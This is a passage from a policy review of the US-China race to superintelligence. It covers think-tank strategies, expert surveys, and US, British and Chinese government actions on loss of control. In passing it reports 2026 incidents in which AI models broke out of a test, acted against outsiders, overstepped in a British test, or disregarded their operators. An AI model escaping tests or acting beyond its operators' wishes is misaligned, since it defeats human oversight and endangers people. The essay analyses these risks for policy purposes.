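| Acceleration | Acceleration | Trust markets, competition and rapid iteration to produce safety along the way |

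Only Moratorium and Deterrence would definitely stop American frontier development. Under Deterrence, the United States stops first and then uses every means it has to stop the rest of the world. This differs from MAIM, in which rivals threaten each other. Other countries would have to believe that the United States had stopped, and verifying this would be as hard for them as checking on China is for Americans.

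The choice among the seven depends on five open questions. The table sorts the possible answers by whether they strengthen the case for pressing ahead or for restraint.

| Uncertainty | Favours pressing ahead | Favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will AI be too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Not soon, or people are in more danger without it | Soon |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Yes | No |
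| Can people cooperate to restrain AI development? | No | Yes |
| Can one actor gain a decisive advantage? | Yes, and the United States could keep it | No |
| Can technology controls suppress AI programs? | No, so others will press ahead anyway | Yes |

The last two rows are simplified. If nobody can gain a decisive advantage, one reason for racing disappears, but that alone is no reason to stop. If controls can suppress foreign programs, both Dominance and Deterrence become easier. Strategists also have to combine the answers. Someone who thinks the danger is close and cooperation is possible would probably choose Moratorium. If cooperation is impossible but suppression would work, the same person is left with Deterrence. If neither cooperation nor suppression would work, that person is left with the settlements.

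RAND treats a decisive advantage that the United States could keep as a reason to act alone. Katzke and Futerman assume the same advantage and conclude that acting alone would be a disaster. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Katzke and Futerman mostly dispute whether a country could keep the advantage. It would not if it were attacked before it finished or lost control of what it built.

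The five uncertainties Clark lists do not include whether haste makes a loss of control more likely. A strategist could settle all five and still not know how much safer a careful American project would be than a hurried one.

### When waiting is worth it

The advice to keep options open depends on a government being able to learn in time whether the danger is close, and to stop if it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is an even chance the danger is close. Building superintelligence is worth 100 if the danger is not close and −300 if it is, and holding back is worth 0 either way. A government that had to choose today should hold back, because building is worth −100 on average. If it could carry on, find out in time, and stop if the danger turned out to be close, it would average 50, so keeping the choice open would be worth up to 50.

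Suppose the government recognises the danger and manages to stop only half the time. Its average falls to −25, and it would have done better to hold back from the start. In this example, waiting is the better policy only if the government succeeds at least two-thirds of the time.

Several of RAND's recommendations would raise that figure. RAND wants tools for understanding frontier systems at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, people in government who know how to regulate AI, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. Fear of losing control partly motivated these changes in advice, so the paper reaches the middle grade of traction. But until the tools exist, a country that keeps its options open will continue to race by default. Clark thinks current American strategy is mostly Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights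 or brakes.

RAND's earlier papers had been moving towards this position. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) offered six archetypal strategies and ended with several "no-regret steps", measures that make sense whichever strategy the country adopts. This is a sensible way to get people who disagree to start work, but it leaves out the hardest decision, which is whether to slow down or speed up. Either choice would be a mistake in some possible future, so neither can be a no-regret step.

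Frelinger and Mueller's April 2026 proposal to ride out the arrival of AGI has the same gap. They want a sturdier AI industry and new ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without disrupting American progress. These measures would help if the main danger is what rivals do to each other during a race, but they would do little about an American lab that loses control of its own system.

### Whether to trade catastrophe against advantage

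Two other RAND papers go further in principle. One of them, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), names two conditions for enjoying the benefits of AI. People must be able to live alongside AI while keeping "meaningful agency", and the world's security arrangements must be stable enough to let them build that way of life. Each condition depends on the other. If this is right, a race that destabilised relations between great powers would endanger human control even if no lab neglected safety.

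*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) takes the strictest position. It borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that depend on who you are, such as a president's duty to protect Americans, and reasons that apply to everyone, such as the reason to prevent grave harm to anybody. The paper argues that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies a leader may consider at all, rather than be weighed against national interest, which should decide only among the strategies that remain.

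Under Cibralic's rule, some risks are too great whatever the prize. This rejects weighing the gain from haste against its danger, which would let a large enough prize justify any risk. The rule works well if holding back is safe. But in Katzke and Futerman's example, building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and leaving it to China carries a 20% chance, so a limit of 5% would forbid both. To use the rule, strategists need to decide whether a state that holds back is responsible for the risk its rival then creates.

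### Whether a faster race would be safer

Some strategists think speed could help. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) openly disagree about whether it could. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the volume's five papers.

Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more open race would shorten that period, and that AGI, once it existed, might even help governments predict each other's behaviour. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the pace itself is dangerous. He argues that rivalry leads companies and countries to skimp on safety and security, as companies already do, and that the consequences get worse as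 AI becomes more capable. He also warns that the same pressure discourages careful regulation.

Kreps has a point that a longer period of ambiguity means more exposure to the risk of war. If each year carried a 3% chance of war, the chance would be 26% over ten years and 14% over five. Halving the wait would then be worthwhile unless the extra haste raised the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by more than about 12 percentage points. The two therefore disagree about the size of these risks, which nobody has measured.

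But the argument for speed also requires openness, and the volume's editors doubt that the two go together. They say the outcome of the dispute probably depends on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure and whether that pressure also makes states less open. Events since then favour Brundage. By late 2026 development was very fast, but it had not brought the clarity Kreps hoped for, because the leading American labs held models far stronger than anything outsiders could examine.

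Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, doubt that traditional arms control can slow anyone down, because inspectors could rarely tell military AI from civilian AI without prying into a country's secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinctive hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of markets. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a treaty, at least for superintelligence.

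The cartel could make a surprise attack less likely. It would do less to prevent loss of control, because a civilian system can escape as easily as a military one. The models that acted against outsiders in the summer of 2026 came from commercial developers.

### Doubts about the prize

A strategist can oppose a race without fearing a loss of control. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, James Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every enemy weapon at once, using a plan it could never rehearse in real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

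If Fearon is right, the decisive advantage that motivates both the race and the main argument against it does not exist. Fearon worries more that individuals and small groups will misuse AGI to make weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies through subversion, but a government can share that worry and still race.

Karl Mueller gives the main reason Fearon's argument might not calm anyone. Stability depends on what leaders believe, so Beijing might attack even if its fear of being disarmed were baseless. Mueller therefore considers how a state could prevent such attacks by protecting its AI facilities, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring rivals, for example by sharing technology. But it is hard to threaten retaliation for sabotage or a cyberattack that nobody can trace.

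Other institutes doubt the value of winning for more ordinary reasons. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, by Andrew Lohn, argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee economic, social or military benefits. A better AI has to produce a competitive advantage, and its owner then has to use that advantage to defeat an opponent who is resisting. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some cases, but says bottlenecks and countermeasures will limit how many, and that one side's superiority may be too small or too brief to matter. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticizes national security circles for imagining a sprint to AGI that will be over in a few years, and recommends preparing for a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Also from RAND, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience and risk management as parts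 of competing well.

Stokes's report for CNAS combines this doubt with some concern about control. It lists five ways AGI could shift the balance of power, including economic growth, new military capabilities, and large-scale misalignment or loss of control. None of its nine recommendations would slow American development. One is to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if coming second is survivable. This could also be reckless, because a country that stole a system its makers could barely control would know even less about how to control it.

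These authors all weaken the case for a crash program, but mostly by lowering the estimated value of finishing first. Someone persuaded by them would stop hurrying because they expected to gain little from winning, and might start hurrying again if a new model gave them reason to expect a large gain.

### The case for dominance

Advocates of American dominance often begin with China's intentions. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a hawkish defence think tank, attacks the Pentagon's hope for a "decent peace" that Beijing could live with, arguing that Washington "cannot decide for China whether there will be a 'decent peace'". In its view, the Chinese Communist Party is building up its military and technology for goals "fundamentally at odds with U.S. ones", including an invasion of Taiwan. It also says that China has "a strong preference for international arms control on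 AI technologies", which it presents as a reason for Americans to be wary.

China's liking for negotiations can support either side. In a trust dilemma, a cautious state hopes to find a rival that prefers mutual restraint. But the Soviet Union also signed a treaty against biological weapons and then expanded its program. An agreement would depend on whether China complied, and its liking for negotiations is weak evidence either way.

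A second NIPP paper argues that the ingredients of AI power, such as chip factories, talent and energy, are ones "for which arms control's machinery was never built". Vaynman and Volpe largely agree. The paper also quotes Vice President J.D. Vance, who went to a Paris summit in February 2025 to talk about opportunity and told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". NIPP describes the United States as now "publicly committed to winning a race".

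Segal makes a milder version of the case in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank and membership organisation. He wants the United States to keep its lead through close ties with the labs and rules that favour innovation. He says superintelligence is "not a given", but warns that if the labs did achieve it, they could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. This is close to the danger Katzke and Futerman see in a successful project, except that here a company would seize power. Segal proposes a better balance between the labs and the state rather than a slower pace.

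These arguments, like Kuiken's defence of the crash program, do not show that an American superintelligence would obey Americans. Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers make a stronger case because they at least address the problem, arguing that a lead allows time for safety work.

### What surveys of security professionals show

No survey seems to have asked international relations scholars about a race to superintelligence. Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2026) regularly poll such scholars in the United States, but they devoted their March 2026 poll to the Iran War. Three surveys have asked security and foreign policy professionals about related matters.

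| Survey | Respondents | Dates | A relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology | 111 US national security practitioners | April–July 2026 | 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would accept |
| CFR | 362 foreign policy experts, mostly in North America | April–June 2026 | Over 70% think a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent |
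| Atlantic Council | 447 strategists and forecasters | November–December 2025 | 56% expect AI's effect over ten years to be positive |

The first is the most useful. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of its respondents had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The 61% figure covers those who answered two questions, about how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the second question asked how much risk they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI, which is close to asking whether the race is worth the risk.

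The 61% of respondents who put the risk at or above their limit include people whose two figures were equal, though the survey report says at one point that most respondents think the risk exceeds their limit. A catastrophe here means at least ten million deaths, and only 40% of respondents gave it even a 5% chance by 2050. So, if the same people answered both questions, at least a third of the 61% thought a catastrophe was less than 5% likely and still put that risk at or above their limit. The majority includes many people who would tolerate almost no risk, as Cibralic recommends, as well as people who expect a catastrophe.

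Respondents thought a loss of control was much more likely than a catastrophe. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. The institute's press release misreported this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. According to Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the lead author said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which overstates an already alarming estimate.

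Together, the two results suggest that most of these practitioners do not equate losing control with mass death, even though the press release describes a scenario with no way to regain control. They seem to be imagining something less severe than the human extinction that Stix and colleagues found in researchers' accounts of strict loss of control. This would help explain why people who expect to lose control might still want to lead the race.

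Respondents' other answers were also mixed. About 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding agency to AI. The most common complaint about American defences, at 59%, was slow response. Yet according to the foreword, respondents already prefer a balance between speed and safety that leans towards caution. They also saw no institution able to act on a warning that control was slipping, which a government would need if it wanted to wait and stop in time.

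The sample was not random, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, so the same people might well give higher figures now.

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that more than 80% of the experts CFR surveyed expect AI governance to remain fragmented in 2035. More than 70% think a serious accident would make it more coherent, and a similar share say the same of a binding treaty. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes this as 70% calling an accident "the most likely trigger for change", but the experts were judging what an accident would do if it happened. They may be right about that, since players in RAND's exercises also turned to cooperation after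 a disaster, but Tan's model is a reason to doubt it.

The CFR survey is also relevant to decisive advantage. In it, 54% of respondents expect dozens of states and other groups to be able to build frontier AI by 2035, and 46% expect two or three. Respondents could not predict a single winner, because the most concentrated end of the scale was two to three actors. Only 12% of those who gave their sector worked for a national government, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older.

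In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, 63% of respondents expected the world to be worse off in ten years, but AI was not the main cause of their pessimism. IFLScience reports that 58% expected AGI by 2036 and 56% thought AI's effect would be positive, so many strategists evidently expect AGI soon without fearing it.

### Former officials and officers

The clearest call for restraint from people who once held high office is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. In the version CyberScoop printed, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They include Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama (Fortune, 2025); Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, once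 Donald Trump's chief strategist. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, lists almost 65,000 signatures, including those of seven former members of Congress from both parties.

Mullen and Rice matter more here than the total number of signatories, because they have sat in the meetings where presidents weigh such risks. By signing, they went further than anything in RAND's Freedom of Action. But the statement does not mention China or specify who would enforce the ban, so their signatures do not show what they would advise if China refused to stop. The signatures also do not show that they accept the self-defeat claim, since someone could support a ban because they think superintelligence is dangerous however fast it is developed.

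In the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, and Philip Reiner, the institute's head, urge labs to build up independent testing instead of pouring resources into "the capability race everyone is already running". They warn that shipping faster without such testing means learning through painful experience who was right about losing control, though they do not ask labs to stop racing.

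Less prominent voices have taken up the theme. In *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses*, Santomauro (2026), a submarine force veteran writing in a small Nevada outlet, doubts that being first will mean much "if the system can't be reliably controlled", though he blames speed without accountability, not speed itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from the Marine Corps University Press, asks military leaders to see AGI competition as "an existential contest for the future of human civilization", which an officer could take as a reason for restraint or for winning by any means.

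### A small circle

Much of this literature comes from a few people, so when several of these papers agree, they should not be counted as independent judgments. Mueller wrote for the Perry World House volume, helped write the strategy for riding out AGI, and was one of the RAND critics of MAIM. Mazarr, another of those critics, also proposed the alternative based on restraint and resilience and helped write the paper on six strategies. Joel Predd helped edit the Perry World House volume and was an author of both *Finding Common Ground* and the report on RAND's Two Moonshots exercise. Jim Mitre, another of the volume's editors, testified to the Senate and gave the keynote when the Institute for Security and Technology launched its survey.

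The funding also comes from a small group. RAND's *Geopolitics of AGI* work is funded by gifts and income from operations. The funders named in the volume with Perry World House include Open Philanthropy, which also paid for Danzig's report, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence and supported the survey of 111 practitioners. A different funder, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, supported CFR's survey, according to CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*.

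RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says that donors have no influence over its findings. There is some evidence for this, since donors worried about AI helped pay for the volume in which Kreps argues for a faster race. But funders can still affect which questions people study. Philanthropists who fear a loss of control have paid for much of the work on it, so the number of papers on the subject is weak evidence of how many strategists share that fear.

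## What governments have done about the warning

Government actions are better evidence than papers or surveys of how far anyone has accepted the self-defeat claim, because a government that slows down its own companies gives something up, while a strategist who recommends restraint does not. Governments can change how fast companies develop AI, what the state spends money on, or only what officials plan for. Some policies may reduce the danger without mentioning loss of control, and others may mention it but change nothing.

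It has also become harder to tell what American officials mean by "superintelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence", or SI, the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The term now officially covers ordinary AI, such as a program that sorts customer complaints, so a federal document about SI may not concern systems that outperform people.

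### American plans and orders

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In the foreword, Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan is not binding. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery (*White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*), it directs agencies to speed up AI by removing regulations that might slow it.

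The plan supports research on controlling AI, in a program that the Pentagon's research agency would lead. The stated reason is that armed forces cannot easily use unpredictable systems. The plan therefore treats poor control as an obstacle to using AI, not as a reason to build it more slowly. The research could still help against a more serious loss of control if methods that make a military system predictable also work on a much more capable one.

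Trump came closer to the congressional commission's crash program on 24 November 2025 with the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It says America is in a race for dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the project differs from the commission's. The Energy Department has to join its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train models for particular sciences, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The fields include nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The order does not mention AGI, and the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity of American research.

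The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. It provided no new money, and the work depended on what Congress had appropriated. The commission had wanted the department to have multiyear funding and priority with suppliers, but the order provided neither.

The order does not address loss of control. Its safeguards cover classified information, cybersecurity, supply chains and the vetting of users, which protect the platform from spies and thieves. None of them covers what the AI agents might do, although the order envisages agents directing experiments in robotic laboratories. The order has no provision for stopping an agent that oversteps, as agents did in the British test eight months later.

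In Section 1535 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress came closer to addressing loss of control by requiring a study of how commanders could override an AI system. But the study changes only planning, and the report is not due until 31 January 2027.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that is the closest the US government has come to supervising frontier developers. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes it as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach. The order asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, but companies may refuse. It imposes no licensing, permits or clearance, as Mitchell (2026) notes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

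Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but cancelled the event, explaining, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Mitchell reports that Trump had received calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days instead of 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The episode is unusually direct evidence for what critics of racing describe, that fear of losing a lead weakens safety measures. It is weaker evidence that anyone gave up protection against loss of control, because the order is mostly about something else.

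The concern about the lead was also largely misplaced. If the United States were six months ahead, a 90-day review would not use up half of its lead, or a 30-day review a sixth, because a review before release delays only the release. While the government tests a model, the company can use it in its own research and train the next one. A longer review would have reduced companies' sales somewhat, but it would have taken away very little of the lead that matters in a race to superintelligence.

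For the same reason, the order offers little protection against loss of control. A system can escape while its developers are still testing it or using it internally. The order's tests also focus on different dangers. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes a provision for classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The government's existing testing centre, CAISI, concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

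These are mainly dangers of misuse. An AI would also need hacking skills to escape, so the tests would measure part of the loss-of-control risk. They would not show whether a model tends to disregard what its operators want, which was the problem with Mythos 5.

| Act | How it treats loss of control | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Proposes research on control, so that AI is easier to use in defence | Encourages speed, but is not binding |
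| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Does not mention it | Speeds up the use of AI in science, without new money |
| Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 | Orders a study of human override | Planning |
| Frontier model order, June 2026 | Tests for hacking ability, which is one thing an escape would require | Invites companies to submit to tests before release |

Congress has been no more willing to slow AI development. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, nine days after Trump signed the order, senators of both parties said that America must keep its lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Senator Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more for the country's future than beating China in AI.

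California has gone further than the federal government. Under a law its governor signed in September 2025, large developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, and must report serious incidents. The law does not limit how fast they develop AI, but it still runs against federal policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists, among the president's achievements, a December 2025 order against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that state laws create.

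### Britain

British security officials have named the danger more plainly. In his annual speech on threats in October 2025, Ken McCallum, the director general of the domestic security service MI5, raised the future risk of autonomous AI systems escaping human oversight and control. He said it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm, though he was not forecasting a Hollywood film. He presented the risk as something for MI5 to start examining alongside terrorism and hostile states, so this amounts to planning.

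The UK government has gone beyond planning by funding work on loss of control through the AI Security Institute. It founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Ministers stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime at the time, but loss of control remained part of the institute's work. The institute funds outside research on alignment, and its staff investigated the July 2026 incident and now track how easily people can monitor new models.

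But the institute is not a regulator, so it cannot stop a release, and companies choose whether to give it access. Anthropic, for example, decided to keep a model out of the institute's pre-release testing.

Britain, like Canada, is unlikely to build superintelligence first, so it gives up little by taking the danger seriously. Its example shows that a security service can treat loss of control as a real subject, but the same officials might advise differently if restraint could mean their country losing the lead.

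### What Beijing fears and what it is building

Chinese official texts are more explicit about loss of control than American ones. In September 2025 a national standards committee published version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. It warns that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged that AI remain "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

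There are three reasons not to read too much into China's framework. It is guidance, not law, and does not limit what Chinese companies may train. China is also behind, which gives it an interest in urging everyone to be careful, since the leader has more to lose from caution. Finally, the ruling party seeks control over other parts of society, so by "human control" it may mainly mean its own. None of this shows that the concern is insincere, but Beijing has not yet sacrificed anything for it.

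China's industrial policy, by contrast, strongly promotes AI, though apparently not superintelligence. The "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. This focus on adoption is consistent with Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress.

The fullest recent American account is a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The committees say Chinese state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power keep loss-making developers in business. They also quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They see this as a plan to make other countries depend on Chinese technology,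 and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe it similarly.

If the committees are right about the plan, that is a reason to doubt that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. A state that expected the first superintelligence to be decisive would not want its companies to publish the weights of their best models, because rivals could study and build on them. But the committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Doing so would suggest that Beijing had changed its mind, although it might just want to charge for them.

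China's chip purchases also suggest that it is not sprinting for superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence, because China was building up its own chip industry. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, had reported in September that the licensed chips were not selling. A government sprinting for superintelligence would be expected to buy every good chip it could get now, while one that wanted to be independent of American suppliers in ten years' time might well do without them.

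This evidence is incomplete because H200 sales do not include the advanced chips that Chinese companies have rented in data centres abroad. Companies can also race without the state's involvement. The committees cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The public evidence suggests that Chinese firms are competing close to the frontier while their government aims at industrial strength and independence. That could change quickly, for example if the United States began a crash program.

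### Chip controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of the controls in The Cairo Review, traces them partly to researchers who wanted to limit computing power to prevent misuse of advanced AI. By this account, officials and think tanks turned a general precaution into a policy aimed at China, and came to believe that the country whose company reached AGI first would gain a decisive advantage.

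A state may restrict a rival's access to chips to improve its own chance of building superintelligence first, or to gain time to proceed cautiously. Gladstone's 2024 plan, for example, relied on chip controls to make restraint at home feasible. The two policies differ in how the leading state uses the extra time, and Washington has not used any of it to slow American labs.

Washington has not behaved as if the lead were decisive, either. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States eased its controls on the H200 chip and some mid-range equipment in the months around the May 2026 summit, while China suspended its controls on rare earths until that November. A government that expected the first superintelligence to dominate the world would probably not let its rival buy powerful chips during a thaw in trade relations. Officials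 may have hoped to keep China dependent on American hardware, and they still withheld the best chips. Even so, American policy looks more like an ordinary contest over an important industry than like the policy that would follow from either claim about superintelligence.

The Cairo Review's critic argues that the controls have made the world more dangerous, because if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. This is a version of the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe. The critic also wrote in 2025 that American policy had blocked an international safety regime and would continue to do so. That claim was too strong, because the American and Chinese governments opened talks on AI in 2026 while most of the controls were in force. The talks have produced nothing like a regime, however, and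 mistrust over chips may be one reason.

### The dispute over copying

The House committees' main complaint is that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. In a foreword, the two chairmen wrote that while America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'", Beijing was "using stolen intelligence to close the gap".

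This complaint should worry anyone who thinks a lead will give developers time for safety work. If the comparison with Zhipu's model is right, the American lead in one dangerous ability was about five months. A leader that stopped for three months to work on alignment would have had about two months of its lead left. If copying closed the gap, moving faster would not widen it for long, as Danzig warned.

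The committees drew a different conclusion. They recommended building a competitive American open-weight model, finding out where Chinese models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying and working with allies. Several of these measures would help protect a lead, and the last two might lengthen it. The committees also warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests would miss. The same is true of American models, as the summer's incidents had just shown, but the report, which is about Chinese technology, does not say so.

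An open-weight model also weakens any control that depends on its developer. The committees note that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If an open-weight model ever became able to act against people's wishes, no company or government could recall it. The United States and China therefore share an interest in preventing this, whichever is ahead.

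### From Lima to Beijing

The United States and China made their first agreement on AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the sidelines of a summit in Lima that people, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted saying so publicly for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Both countries probably intended to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons anyway, so the promise required little change. It also covers only the deliberate handover of a decision to AI, not loss of control, which would happen without anyone choosing it.

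Little followed until Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the two sides had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to The Wire China, American media had reported three topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The first topic is close to loss of control. Neither government confirmed the list, and Stan notes that nobody signed anything.

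By September, fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI and the British institute had found AI agents acting against outsiders. The timing suggests that such incidents did more than theory to interest governments, though there were other pressures as well.

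### The incident channel

At the end of Xi's visit, on 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the American term, although the Chinese text did not use it.

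The channel between Washington and Beijing is the closest the two governments have come to official action on a shared danger. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had asked for such a link. In an attack of unknown origin, American officials could use it to ask at once whether China was under attack too. They might not believe the answer, but they could check it against other evidence. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments should get into the habit of talking before they need to.

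Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Both sides also have reasons to stay silent. A government that admitted losing control of a system would reveal how advanced its research was, and might invite sabotage if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how rivals would behave. The channel will probably work best for an incident that has already crossed a border, when it can no longer be hidden.

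A hotline between the US and China does nothing to prevent a loss-of-control incident. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A president who doubts the danger can still want a hotline as a precaution.

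On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". If American and Chinese testers eventually ran the same tests and saw the same failures, their governments' estimates of the danger might move closer together. That would not make either government stop, but each would have one less reason to think the other never would.

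### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

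Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target. He also said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which might not cover it. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

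Even the stricter version would only extend the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to other forces, limiting what commanders delegate. It would not apply to a commercial model that escaped from a laboratory, and it would not resolve Danzig's doubt about relying on a human in the loop.

The competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He said that keeping the lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and that human involvement in military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

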